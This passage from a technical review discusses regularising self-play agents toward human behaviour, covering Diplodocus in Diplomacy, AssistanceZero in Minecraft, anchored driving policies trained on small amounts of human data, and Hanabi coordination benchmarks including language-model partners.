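The trial also didn't measure how well people and agents coordinate at a first meeting, because an expert who plays ten games with an agent can learn its habits and work around them, as people did with the self-play agents in Overcooked.

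Even if the advantage is real, nobody knows which step produced it. The plain best response lacked three things: the improved partners, the penalty during training and the search during play. Hu and colleagues could not run enough human games to test these separately. Search alone might explain the whole difference, since it prevents gross errors whatever the agent learned from. Adding the same search to the plain best response would help test this.

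### A range of weights in Diplomacy

Bakhtin and colleagues applied the same idea to no-press Diplomacy with DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL). It differs from piKL-hedge only in that each player draws a new λ from a distribution in every imaginary round of a turn, then chooses orders by the usual rule with that weight. The search therefore accounts for opponents who sometimes play almost perfectly and sometimes play by habit.

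The agent does not draw its own final orders in the same way. It attributes the whole range of weights to the players in its search, then plays with a low weight itself. The two choices together cover several familiar methods:

| Weight attributed to players in general | Weight the agent uses itself | Resulting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | Very large | The clone |
| Very large | Zero | A best response to the clone |
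| Zero | Zero | Equilibrium search without human data in its objective |
| A range from low to high | Low | The approach of Bakhtin and colleagues |

The simulated opponents respond as if the agent were an ordinary member of the population, because real opponents do not know which weight it is using. The agent can then use accurate forecasts without shifting the conventions they contain.

During a game, the agent assumes that each player's weight is equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, and it uses 0.0001 for its own play. If one set of orders is worth 0.001 more than another, on a scoring scale from 0 to 1, a weight of 0.0001 multiplies its odds by 22,000, while a weight of 0.1 multiplies them by only 1.01. The penalty therefore hardly restrains the agent's own choices. Human conventions influence its play mainly through its forecasts of other players and what its networks learned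 in training. It uses higher weights on the first turn to make its openings more varied and closer to those of human players.

#### Training with two kinds of player

The agent, Diplodocus, trains much like DORA, the earlier agent that learned entirely from self-play. The main differences are that Diplodocus starts from networks trained on human games and uses DiL-piKL instead of the ordinary equilibrium search. The anchor is a clone trained on about 46,000 online games, using only the orders of the better half of players.

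Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions, Diplodocus-Low and Diplodocus-High. In training, players have weights of 0.0001 or 0.1 in the Low version and 0.01 or 0.1 in the High version. The orders played in training games also come from randomly chosen weights, so the networks train on positions that arise from both habitual and highly optimised play. The value network learns to estimate a position's value if the players continue in a human way but blunder less than the clone.

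Adding players that only maximise reward could also bring back drift. In the earlier A/B game, people usually choose A, but a pair that chooses B earns slightly more. Suppose half of the players are reward maximisers and the other half have λ = 1. If all the reward maximisers play B, the others play it 12 per cent of the time, so a random partner plays B in 56 per cent of games. B becomes the better choice above 48 per cent, so the reward maximisers keep playing it. If they make up less than about 42 per cent of the population, they switch to A. The share of human-like players can therefore matter as much as their weight λ. Starting from the clone gives additional protection against drift.

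#### Results against other agents

Bakhtin and colleagues first placed each agent in 1,000 games with a varied population of artificial players. Diplodocus-Low scored 29 per cent and Diplodocus-High 28, each with a standard error of one point. BRBot, the best response to the clone, scored 18, and the self-play agents without a penalty scored 13 to 20. But the population may have favoured Diplodocus, because five of the eight agents in it also used DiL-piKL.

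In Diplomacy, most of the benefit of DiL-piKL appears only when it is used in training as well as during play. In another comparison from the study, the researchers applied it only during play, with networks trained purely on human games, and it scored little or no better than search without a penalty. The same search brought a large improvement when they applied it to networks that had also trained with it.

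### The Diplomacy tournament

The tournament consisted of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Every game had six people and one agent, and each of four agents played 50 games. The people knew that an agent was present but not which player it was. They received an hourly wage rather than prizes, to discourage collusion. Each game had a random chance of ending at the start of every game year from 1909 onwards, to keep games to a few hours. The contractor who ran the tournament mistakenly ended many of the first 80 or so games too early.

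An equal share of the score would be 14.3 per cent. The researchers also calculated Elo ratings, which adjust for the opponents' strength and the starting country (France, for example, has an easier start than England). The ratings rank the 43 human and AI participants who played at least five games.

| Rank | Participant | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Diplodocus-High | 181 | 27% ± 4 | 50 |
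| 2 | Human | 162 | 25% ± 6 | 13 |
| 3 | Diplodocus-Low | 152 | 26% ± 4 | 50 |
| 4 | Human | 138 | 22% ± 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Human | 136 | 22% ± 3 | 57 |
| 6 | BRBot | 119 | 23% ± 4 | 50 |
| 32 | DORA | −20 | 13% ± 3 | 50 |

Two people had higher averages than either version of Diplodocus, but one played only two games and the other only one.

The tournament is good evidence that Diplodocus plays at expert level among people and far better than DORA. It does not establish that Diplodocus is better than the best humans or BRBot. The gap of four percentage points between Diplodocus-High and BRBot has a standard error of nearly six. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge both limits and point out that Diplodocus outscored BRBot by a much wider margin in games among artificial players.

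#### What expert reviewers thought

The three expert reviewers, who each saw seven games by every agent, all named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human-like and the one they would most like to work with. They disagreed sharply about the details, with one calling Diplodocus-Low exceptional and another calling it very weak, possibly because each reviewer saw different games.

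The reviewers also found faults in how Diplodocus cooperated. One said that Diplodocus-High signals and supports allies much as people do, but often keeps proposing the same alliance after its favoured ally declines. Another thought that Diplodocus-Low reconsidered its alliances every turn, sometimes before its earlier signals had brought results. Both versions had learned human conventions, but evidently not how to handle a particular person.

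A later account fits an agent that understands human signals but uses a low weight for its own moves. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, a Diplomacy expert who had worked on Meta's related agent Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus used moves with no tactical purpose to signal cooperation. It also kept finding strategies that experienced players would avoid, often abandoning areas they considered vital in order to take others that were easier to defend.

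### Later trials with people

Few later trials have tested this family of methods with people. Cicero also plans with a form of piKL, but it plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in writing. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) reports that Cicero won 20 of 24 games. People filled 69 of the 168 seats and copies of Cicero filled the other 99, so Cicero would have won about 14 games if all players had been equally strong. The result is evidence of Cicero's strategic skill, but it does not separate the effect of the penalty from that of the negotiation.

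The clearest trial from 2025 applies the penalty to the model of the human instead of to the agent. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. The person can see a plan of the finished house, but the assistant must infer it from what the person builds. The researchers trained the assistant with simulated builders and compared two kinds, clones and piKL models that add search to the same clones. The clones had learned from only 18 building sessions by five people.

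| Simulated builder | Error in predicting people who build alone | House completed after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on reward alone (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
| Best clone | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL with the same clone | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The behavioural clone predicted individual actions slightly better, but the piKL model built at nearly the speed of real people. In simulation, assistants trained with piKL builders generally worked best with other kinds of builder. The assistant then trained as a best response, with no penalty for departing from human play.

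Sixteen people each built a house four times, in varying order: alone, with this assistant, with one trained to imitate a human assistant, and with a human expert. They needed significantly fewer building actions with this assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. The trial did not include an assistant trained with a plain clone as its simulated builder, so it does not show how much the better human model contributed.

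Most other recent trials have tested agents that adapt to their partner during play. In an Overcooked trial with 36 people, half preferred the agent from *CooT* (2025) to the other agents they played with, and participants often said it coordinated better as the rounds went on. Twenty-five people found the agent from *NestRL* (2026) more adaptive and less tiring to work with than an earlier method. The agent from *Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) earned 22 to 47 per cent more reward with people than the comparison method.

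The reviewers found this kind of adaptation missing in Diplodocus-High, and it need not replace the anchor. Hu and colleagues suggest tailoring the penalty to each partner, so that over repeated games it pulls the agent towards that partner's habits.

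## How much human data the anchor needs, with evidence from driving

In the most thorough study of this question, anchoring a self-play driver to half an hour of recorded human driving cut the collisions it caused by about two-thirds. The agent also needed the equivalent of 63 years of simulated practice, in scenes built from tens of thousands of real roads. Earlier driving studies had shown that an anchor policy helps, but not how much human data it needs.

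### A first test with 200 scenes

Cornelisse and Vinitsky applied regularised self-play to driving in 2024. They trained a behavioural cloning policy to imitate the driver of the recording car in 200 nine-second scenes, or 30 minutes of driving, and then trained agents through self-play in the same scenes. The results below come from 10,000 new scenes.

| | Self-play: reached goal | Self-play: collided | Recorded traffic: reached goal | Recorded traffic: collided | Recorded traffic: left the road |
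|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 49% | 14.1% | 44% | 14.4% | 19.1% |
| Self-play, no anchor | 86% | 8.9% | 67% | 27.3% | 7.0% |
| Self-play with anchor | 87% | 6.4% | 76% | 14.7% | 9.3% |

The two self-play agents look similar when they drive among copies of themselves. Among recorded human drivers, the agent without an anchor collides almost twice as often as the anchored one. The clone collides about as rarely as the anchored agent, but it reaches its goal much less often. It also leaves the road in a fifth of its runs, which ends those runs and prevents any later collisions.

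The anchor matters most where paths cross. In the training scenes, the agent without an anchor collided in 40 to 65 per cent of runs in which its path crossed at least one other vehicle's. The anchored agent's collision rate stayed within about 5 to 8 percentage points of its self-play rate, however many paths crossed. More than 70 per cent of the recorded paths cross no other vehicle's, so much of this difference doesn't show in the averages. After watching 50 scenes, the researchers concluded that the anchored agent kept more distance from other vehicles and drove more like the recorded drivers, which made it better at anticipating other vehicles.

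The simulator ran at 2,000 steps per second, so 140 million steps of training took five days, and the agents were still improving when training ended. The researchers examined 200 of the anchored agent's runs in recorded traffic and found that it failed in 6 per cent of the training scenes and 21 per cent of the new ones. About a third of the failures were collisions in which the agent had not anticipated what a human driver would do. The gap between training and new scenes suggests that 200 scenes were too few to teach general driving skill. The study did not vary the amount of human data, so it is impossible to tell whether 30 minutes was also too little for the anchor.

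### A larger anchor

Chang and colleagues used far more human data. Their anchor was a traffic model trained on the full Waymo training set of about 500,000 scenes. They scored realism with a public benchmark, the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which runs a policy 32 times in each scene and measures how probable the real driver's speed, spacing and position on the road are, given those runs.

Self-play without an anchor scored 0.710. Adding an anchor cloned with a small network raised the score to 0.716, and using the large traffic model instead raised it to 0.741. The best pure imitation model scored 0.766. Both anchors learned from the Waymo training set, so the amount of recorded driving does not explain why the large one did better. The large anchor could see the whole scene and had received extra training on its own simulated driving. Its accuracy is probably not the whole explanation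 either, because much weaker versions of it worked almost as well.

The method also raised the realism score of simulated pedestrians and cyclists from 0.668 with the small clone to 0.729. In the experiments with cars, however, pedestrians and cyclists followed their recorded paths during training. As Cornelisse and colleagues point out, human behaviour therefore influenced the cars through both the anchor and these recorded paths, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the anchor.

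The realism score also has flaws. In one scene, the agent received a low score for driving straight on without crossing the kerb, because the real driver had turned into a car park. The score can also favour an agent that repeats errors in the recordings, such as a path that sensor noise has shifted off the road.

### A city with no recorded drivers

The anchor's convention can be wrong for the place where the policy will drive. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) cloned drivers from Boston and adapted the clone to Singapore, where traffic keeps left. They used no recorded driving from Singapore. They generated scenes from the city's map, speed limits and typical traffic density, then trained the clone in those scenes through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the original Boston clone's behaviour.

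The unadapted clone reached its destination in 42 per cent of runs in Singapore and scored 0.68 for realism. After training, it reached its destination in 87 to 94 per cent of runs, depending on which saved version the researchers picked, and its realism score rose to about 0.76. A clone trained on 3,200 Singapore scenes, or eight hours of local driving, reached its destination in only 55 per cent of runs and scored 0.70 for realism.

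Both the anchor and the local map were necessary. A policy trained by self-play in Singapore without the Boston clone reached nearly every destination but drove less like a person. Self-play with the clone in Boston scenes improved the results in Singapore only a little. Replacing the Boston clone with one trained on the eight hours of Singapore driving, then continuing with self-play in Singapore, gave only modestly better results.

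The agent probably learned which side of the road to use from the map, because the generated starting points and destinations lay in lanes with a known direction. An agent that kept to the Boston side would meet oncoming cars or miss its destination, so the reward could outweigh the penalty for departing from the cloned policy. In the reverse transfer, from Singapore to Boston, the Singapore clone kept left in one scene and hit an oncoming car head-on, while the adapted agent moved to the right.

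These results provide little evidence of how well the agent would coordinate with Singapore's drivers. Most of the gain came from staying on the road. Off-road failures fell from 36.0 to 0.9 per cent of runs, while collision failures fell from 3.9 to 0.7 per cent. The generated traffic was also sparse, as vehicles were typically 124 metres from their nearest neighbour, compared with 27 metres in the test scenes. In the main test, the policy drove every vehicle, so it encountered no human behaviour. Wang and colleagues note that a map cannot supply information about local driving culture.

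### From ten minutes to thirty hours

In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues measured how the result depends on the amount of human driving data. They trained clones on 67, 200, 1,200 and 12,000 scenes, or about 10 minutes, 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours of driving. Each clone then anchored an agent that took 20 billion steps in self-play with the sparse reward described earlier. During training, the policy also controlled the pedestrians and cyclists, so no recorded human movement reached the agent except through the anchor. A complete run took 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

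The comparison was SMART, an imitation model that predicts how the traffic in a scene will move. Its strongest version was trained on the whole Waymo training set, which contains 52 days of driving even counting only the recording cars. Each policy drove the recording car through 10,000 held-out scenes of recorded traffic.

| Policy | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
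|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no anchor | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| SMART | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human data achieves nearly all of the reduction in at-fault collisions. The collision rates for 30 minutes, 3 hours and 30 hours differ by less than their reported margins of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. These figures are for the best of the trained policies, so a typical training run may do somewhat worse.

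SMART, also trained on half an hour of Waymo's recordings, caused collisions in one scene in eight, which suggests that the recordings are not so uniform that any method could learn from that amount. The comparison favours the self-play agents in one respect, because they receive their destination as an input, whereas SMART predicts from the scene and past movement. It is therefore fairer to compare collisions than completed journeys.

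The anchor also changed how the agents drove. Without it, they finished their journeys in 3.8 seconds on average, because discounting makes a reward worth more the sooner it arrives. With it, they took 6.4 seconds, kept a greater following distance and gave way at junctions. Their collisions were milder too. In 23 per cent of at-fault collisions without the anchor, and 2 per cent with it, the change in speed at impact exceeded 15 miles per hour, the level above which serious injury becomes much more likely.

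### What the anchor did not improve

The benefit of using only ten minutes of data is doubtful. At-fault collisions fell by little more than the margins of error, while total collisions rose from 2.7 to 3.9 per cent. The 10-minute clone probably predicted human driving poorly outside the few scenes it had learned from. Its loss on held-out driving was 15.7, compared with 5.3 for the 30-minute clone and 1.6 for the 3-hour clone. A loss that high is a sign of the overconfidence described earlier.

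Even the 30-minute anchor cut at-fault collisions by about two-thirds but total collisions by only about a quarter. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other vehicle was in front and the agent was moving towards it. Subtracting at-fault collisions from the total leaves 0.6 per cent without an anchor and 1.3 per cent with the 30-minute one, so other vehicles ran into the anchored agent about twice as often. The anchored agent drives more slowly, and replayed cars do not brake for it. The true benefit probably lies between the two reductions, because the at-fault measure favours a cautious agent and the total includes crashes that an attentive human in the other vehicle would have prevented.

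All the anchored agents left the road about twice as often as the agent without an anchor. The rates are low, but the reward penalises leaving the road as heavily as a collision, so anchoring evidently made the agents somewhat less skilled.

Realism rose from 0.680 to 0.725 with 30 minutes of data and then stopped improving. SMART, with 52 days of data, reached 0.755. Cornelisse and colleagues suspect that the quality of the clone, rather than the amount of data, now limits realism. Because the realism score is flawed, the remaining gap to SMART is less worrying than the collisions.

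The most serious shortfall appeared in difficult traffic. The researchers picked the 200 held-out scenes in which the recording car's path crossed other paths most often, and ran each policy ten times in each scene. They repeated the test with reactive traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a set of rules that keeps each car in the centre of its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead.

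| Human driving used for the anchor | Recorded traffic: at-fault | Recorded traffic: all collisions | IDM traffic: at-fault | IDM traffic: all collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 8.7% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.0% | 6.9% | 3.1% | 7.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.6% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| 3 hours | 2.8% | 5.2% | 3.6% | 6.5% |
| 30 hours | 2.1% | 4.2% | 2.2% | 5.2% |

With anchors made from 30 minutes of driving or more, the agents caused collisions in 2.1 to 2.8 per cent of these runs, roughly three to four times their rate in ordinary scenes. The full-data version of SMART caused them in 2.7 per cent. On at-fault collisions, then, the anchored agents tie with SMART and have a smaller lead over plain self-play than in ordinary scenes, although Cornelisse and colleagues write that they keep the same lead over both baselines. The anchored agents are still far better than SMART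 at completing the journey.

More data also seems to help more in these scenes. Increasing the data from 30 minutes to 30 hours lowered total collisions with recorded traffic from 6.0 to 4.2 per cent. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from 200 different scenes and one policy per row, but we would expect this result if half an hour of driving contains few difficult encounters.

### Why half an hour can be enough

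A clone that drives by itself must learn from human data what to do in every situation it might reach. An anchor needs less from the data, because self-play teaches the agent to steer, brake and avoid obstacles. The human data only has to show which of several workable ways of driving people use. The 20 observed moves in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic experiment served the same purpose on a smaller scale.

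Suppose 90 per cent of drivers handle a common situation one way and the rest another. If you watch five drivers and go with the majority, you will identify the usual way 99 per cent of the time. Learning to do it safely at every speed and on every shape of road would take far more examples, but a simulator can supply those.

Among recorded drivers, the 30-hour clone finished almost twice as many journeys cleanly as the 30-minute clone, yet the agents anchored to them did about equally well. Self-play made up for the skill that the weaker clone lacked. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) gives an example of such a skill. Near a car that was slowing to a stop, a driver trained in self-play braked early and then steered around it. A cloned driver did not, because its data held too few of the moments that come before such a stop.

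More simulation does not replace human data, however. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, trained driving policies by self-play alone for 100 billion steps and tested them at intervals. With a simple reward, the rate of at-fault collisions stayed close to zero in traffic trained the same way. The rate was about ten times as high in IDM traffic, where extra training brought no steady improvement, and it was highest in recorded human traffic.

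#### What the result depends on

The first requirement is a fast simulator. Cornelisse and colleagues used one that runs about 390,000 steps per second on a single graphics card, nearly 200 times as fast as the one in the 2024 study. Without that speed, training for 20 billion steps would be impractical, and the policy would have to learn skill as well as convention from the human data.

The simulator also needs varied scenes. With a 30-minute anchor, agents caused collisions in 14 per cent of held-out scenes when trained on only 10 scenes, and in 0.7 per cent when trained on 50,000. The training scenes also come from recordings, but they supply only road layouts, starting states and destinations. This data is much easier to obtain than human driving data, but the 30-minute figure does not include it.

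Each destination is the place where the real driver ended up, normally on the correct side of the road, so an agent can learn some human conventions, including part of the route, from the reward. This may be why the agent without an anchor was on average only 2.4 metres to the side of the human path, but 13.3 metres ahead or behind along it. The anchor reduced these errors to 1.3 and 5.6 metres. Much of what the agent learned from the anchor was therefore how fast to drive and when to wait. If it also had to learn the route from the anchor, more human data might be needed.

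A second requirement is a reward that the simulator can compute and that captures most of what matters. A simulator can easily check whether a car arrives without crashing, and human data can supply what that reward omits. The alternative is to add the missing terms to the reward by hand. Cornelisse and colleagues cite GIGAFLOW, a self-play system that learned cautious, natural driving without human examples but needed nine separately tuned reward terms.

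Finally, the convention has to appear in common situations. Two hundred scenes will contain many examples of following another car. An encounter that occurs in one scene in a thousand has only an 18 per cent chance of appearing in 200 scenes, whereas 12,000 scenes would contain about 12 examples. The people in the data also have to share the convention. The drivers recorded here were skilled drivers driving Waymo's own cars, who presumably drive more alike than the public does. Learning from a population with several competing conventions would require more data, and probably an agent that can tell which one its partner is using.

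### Recorded drivers cannot react

The main objection to these collision figures is that recorded drivers never respond to the agent. When two real drivers reach a narrow gap together, one may slow down because the other has edged forward. A recorded driver carries on regardless, so an agent that edges forward can be counted as causing a crash even when a real driver would probably have let it through. The figures can also make an agent look safer than it is, because the recording doesn't show when its driving would have alarmed people or made them brake hard.

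The test also favours agents that drive like the person they replace. Everyone else in the recording had already adjusted to that person, so an agent that follows the same path at the same time will not hit anyone. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the original driver's exact movements, there were no collisions. An agent that arrives three seconds early drives among people who are reacting to a car that is no longer there. The anchored agents stayed 5.9 metres from the human driver's position on average, compared with 14.1 metres without an anchor, which probably explains some of their advantage. Fitting in around people is useful in real traffic, but it is a different ability from mutual adjustment.

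Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents that each drove one car while the rest of the traffic followed its recorded paths. These agents caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of scenes with recorded traffic, a lower rate than any anchored agent's, but their rate was 0.8 to 1.2 per cent in self-play, where the other cars react. The test with recorded traffic is therefore a poor measure of compatibility with people, because it favours agents trained with traffic that never reacts to them.

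The 2024 study found a similar pattern in its 10,000 new scenes. Among agents with an anchor, those trained against recordings collided with recorded traffic less often than those trained in self-play (11.4 versus 14.7 per cent), but reached fewer goals (73 versus 76 per cent). Cornelisse and Vinitsky emphasise the goals and conclude that self-play is better in every test, but the collision rates do not support that conclusion.

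In the hard scenes with IDM drivers, which react to other traffic, the 30-minute anchor lowered at-fault collisions from 3.8 to 2.8 per cent, but the 3-hour anchor lowered them only to 3.6. Plain self-play had a rate of 3.2 per cent when trained on 10,000 scenes instead of 50,000. The anchor's benefit was smaller and less consistent than with recorded drivers, so part of that larger gain could have been an artefact of the test. But IDM cars do not follow human conventions, so an agent that has learned to fit in with people would have less of an advantage among them. They also react mainly to the car in front, which makes them a poor substitute for a person deciding whether to give way.

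In *CounterPlay*, Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested an adapted version of the method with eight kinds of traffic, including IDM, recordings, an imitation model and self-play drivers with different temperaments. They added a human anchor to an agent that had already trained for 100 billion steps, then trained it for another billion. On a 100-point scale for completing journeys safely and smoothly, the anchored agent averaged 58.7 in hard scenes, the same as an agent that continued self-play without the anchor. In randomly chosen scenes, the anchored agent averaged 69.9 and the other 68.2. In hard scenes, the anchored agent scored two points higher than the other with recorded drivers, but six points lower with IDM.

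This is a weaker test of the anchor than it looks, because the original agent's reward already covered comfort and lane position, which left less for human data to add. The anchor was also added after the agent had formed its habits, and in the earlier A/B game a moderate penalty could not always move players off a convention they had both adopted. Wei and colleagues' own method, which replays failed journeys in a bolder or more cautious style, gained about eight points in both kinds of scene, mostly by stopping agents from waiting too long, a problem that a human anchor added late apparently does little to fix.

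None of these studies has yet put its agents in traffic with people who can respond to them. Cornelisse and Vinitsky suggested a better test in 2024, in which agents would share a simulated road with people driving in virtual reality.

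## Choosing between methods and testing the choice fairly

The best method depends on how much human data a designer has, as well as on the simulator, the partners' skill and whether their conventions are arbitrary. In the Hanabi challenge that Dizdarević and colleagues launched in 2025, the best two-player partner for human-like agents was trained without human games. It averaged 21.04 points, while regularised reinforcement learning, using fewer than 2,000 human games, averaged 12.76.

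### What the rival methods do best

#### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, from 2021, keeps agents from inventing private codes. If a partner hints that your newest card is red, agents trained in self-play could come to treat the hint as meaning "discard your oldest card". To estimate a move's value during training, off-belief learning redraws the hidden cards as if the partner had chosen every earlier move at random. The redrawn cards fit the literal hint but don't reflect the hidden meaning, so an agent gains nothing by acting on that meaning.

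The result is a level-1 agent. A level-2 agent interprets earlier moves as if a level-1 agent had made them, and each higher level builds on the one below. Level-1 agents seem to hint mostly at playable cards, so a level-2 agent can infer that a hinted card is probably safe to play.

Fukushima and Puphal found that this process produces the most common human convention without human data. At level 5, 40 per cent of plays come immediately after a colour hint about the card. These plays would fail 41 per cent of the time if the hints were read literally, but they fail less than 1 per cent of the time. People's plays after such hints beat the literal prediction by almost exactly the same margin. Level-5 agents use the finesse less than people do. Only 0.3 per cent of their plays come straight after a colour hint about another card, compared with 2.6 per cent of people's plays.

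Off-belief learning works best with skilled partners whose conventions mostly follow from giving useful hints. The agents' level also matters. Level-1 agents scored an average of 21.09 with copies of themselves but 19.33 with a level-5 partner. Every pairing of different levels from 2 to 5 averaged about 23 or 24.

#### Other-play

Other-play requires the designer to specify which things are interchangeable, so that training can shuffle their labels. It is best suited to teams that agree on the method but write their own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this in Yokai, a cooperative game that other researchers had proposed as an alternative to Hanabi. They built 22 versions of other-play with different technical settings and kept the 11 that played competently. Agents from different versions averaged 4.85 together, compared with 4.89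 for agents from separate runs of the same version. Differences in implementation therefore did little harm in this game, but the study did not include human partners.

#### Diverse populations

Fictitious co-play trains many self-play agents from different random starts and keeps earlier versions of each as less skilled partners. It then trains one agent to work with all of them. Later methods try to make the partners differ in more useful ways. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) penalise training partners for approaching certain states, which forces them to find other ways to do the task.

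They tested several methods in Overcooked. The scores below are averages for agents paired with others from separate training runs of the same method.

| Method | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring | Cramped Room | Forced Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 32 | 41 | 187 | 10 |
| Fictitious co-play | 107 | 166 | 227 | 140 |
| Self-play across many kitchens | 52 | 175 | 219 | 81 |
| State blocking | 168 | 316 | 256 | 160 |

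Populations help most when a modest number of partners can cover the strategies that matter, such as routes around a kitchen. They help less in Hanabi, which allows far more codes than any population can contain. In another test, four agents had to spread out to four destinations, which they could do in 24 ways. Fictitious co-play scored 987 with copies of itself but only 236 when paired with agents from other training runs, while state blocking scored 957 with agents from other runs.

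#### Many environments

Training in thousands of generated kitchens prevents an agent from memorising one routine, so it suits an agent that will face new partners in new places, such as a household robot. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, combined this training with a diverse population of partners. In a task where two agents must meet at the same goal, they tested agents with new partners and new goal positions. An agent trained across many environments by self-play alone scored about half as much as their agent. Agents trained in a single kitchen failed in 100 new ones.

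#### Adaptation during play

An agent with a memory can learn about its partner as they play. Zhang and colleagues encouraged this by training their agent to predict the next state of the game, which depends partly on the partner's move. The partner's skill could then be inferred from the network's internal state. But prediction helps little without varied partners to practise with. Removing a similar prediction task from Kang and colleagues' method lowered its Counter Circuit score from 168 to 142, while removing the state-blocked partners instead lowered it to 38.

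Adaptation works best over many rounds with the same partner, when early mistakes do little harm, as in Alice and Bob's letter game. It suits Hanabi less well, because each misplayed card uses up one of only three lives.

### The Hanabi challenge

Entrants to the challenge, also known as AH2AC2, may train on 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player human games. They register an experiment in advance and receive a key for a single run of 1,000 games with the human proxies, which the organisers keep on their own server. This prevents entrants from training with the proxies or repeating the test until they get a lucky score. The 2025 scores below are the challenge's initial baselines, and newer entries on its public leaderboard may have beaten them.

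| Method | Two players: mean (median) | Three players: mean (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 (22) | Not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-play | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Self-play | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| Clone | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
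| *Outside the data limit:* | | |
| Best response to a full-data clone | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |
| Human proxies together | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

On a 25-point scale, the standard error over 1,000 games cannot exceed 0.4 points. In three-player games, the two-point lead of regularised reinforcement learning over the best response is therefore unlikely to come from lucky deals. But the results include only one trained agent for each method, and another training run might score differently. They leave out off-belief learning with three players because the researchers had no agent trained for that game.

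#### Why the order changed with three players

Regularised reinforcement learning scored about the same in both games. The order changed because the best response lost 7.5 points with the third player.

The likely cause is the clone that the best response trained with. Even clones trained on all the three-player data lost most of their games, and a clone trained on 1,221 games is presumably worse. A best response to such a partner gets little practice in the later part of the game and learns to exploit reactions that people don't have. The agents' predictions of human moves support this. The best response had an average prediction loss of 10.8 with two players and 29.9 with three, while the regularised agent's was below 1 in both. The anchor evidently kept the regularised agent near human play when the clone was too weak to be a useful training partner.

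With two players, the same anchor probably held the agent back. The agent's loss on human moves was 0.96, close to the clone's 0.86, so it may have kept many of the clone's mistakes as well as its conventions. It also trained only with copies of itself. The best response, by contrast, could abandon the clone's bad moves and had to learn to work with a partner that still made them.

The best response also lacked the memory that the clone and the regularised agent had. This makes its two-player win more impressive, but it may explain part of its three-player loss, because more happens between a player's turns in a three-player game. Training a best response with memory would help to show how much of the loss came from lacking it.

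#### What the full data change

When the clone was trained on the full data, the best response scored 3.2 points higher in the two-player game and 6.9 points higher in the three-player game. The larger gain in the three-player game fits the explanation that a weak clone was the problem. In the two-player game, this best response did almost as well with the proxies as the proxies did with each other.

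The full-data results do not show whether regularised reinforcement learning is better than a best response when data are plentiful. The only regularised agents trained on all the data are the proxies themselves, and their score with each other is little evidence of how they would do with an independent partner. The table also has no results for between about 1,900 and 101,000 two-player games, so it cannot show how much human data is needed before it becomes more useful than off-belief learning.

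### Language models as Hanabi partners

Dizdarević and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, without training it on Hanabi. With two players it averaged 5.43 when the prompt described only the current game, and 9.91 when the prompt also explained the community's conventions. Its median was zero both times, so it scored zero in more than half of its games. With the conventions in the prompt, the games in which it scored must have averaged about 20 or more. With three players it averaged 14.38 and 14.62 respectively, slightly above the regularised agent, but 100 games are too few to show a real difference between them.

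*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 language models in games for two to five players. The best models averaged between 15 and 18 points, while experienced people average about 18 to 23. The highest three-player average was 18.0, from Grok-3-mini with a prompt that listed the possible identities of each card and suggested a way to reason about them. These scores are not comparable with the challenge's scores, because a team that lost all its lives kept its points. Under this rule, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 14.2 with two players.

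The models in the comparison date from 2025. Current models are much better at reasoning in general, so they would probably score higher. Fine-tuning also raises scores. Ramesh and colleagues trained a small model on records of other models' games and improved its score by up to 156 per cent, to within three points of OpenAI's much stronger o4-mini.

When two different language models played together, their score reliably fell between the scores each got with copies of itself. Self-play agents with private codes often score much lower than that when paired with each other. The language models were not tested with people. They appeal to a designer with few game records mainly because they can read a written description of the conventions.

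### How far to trust a human proxy

Dizdarević and colleagues used regularised reinforcement learning to build their proxies from the games of one website, and they leave testing the proxies with people to future work. Both facts limit the results, in different ways.

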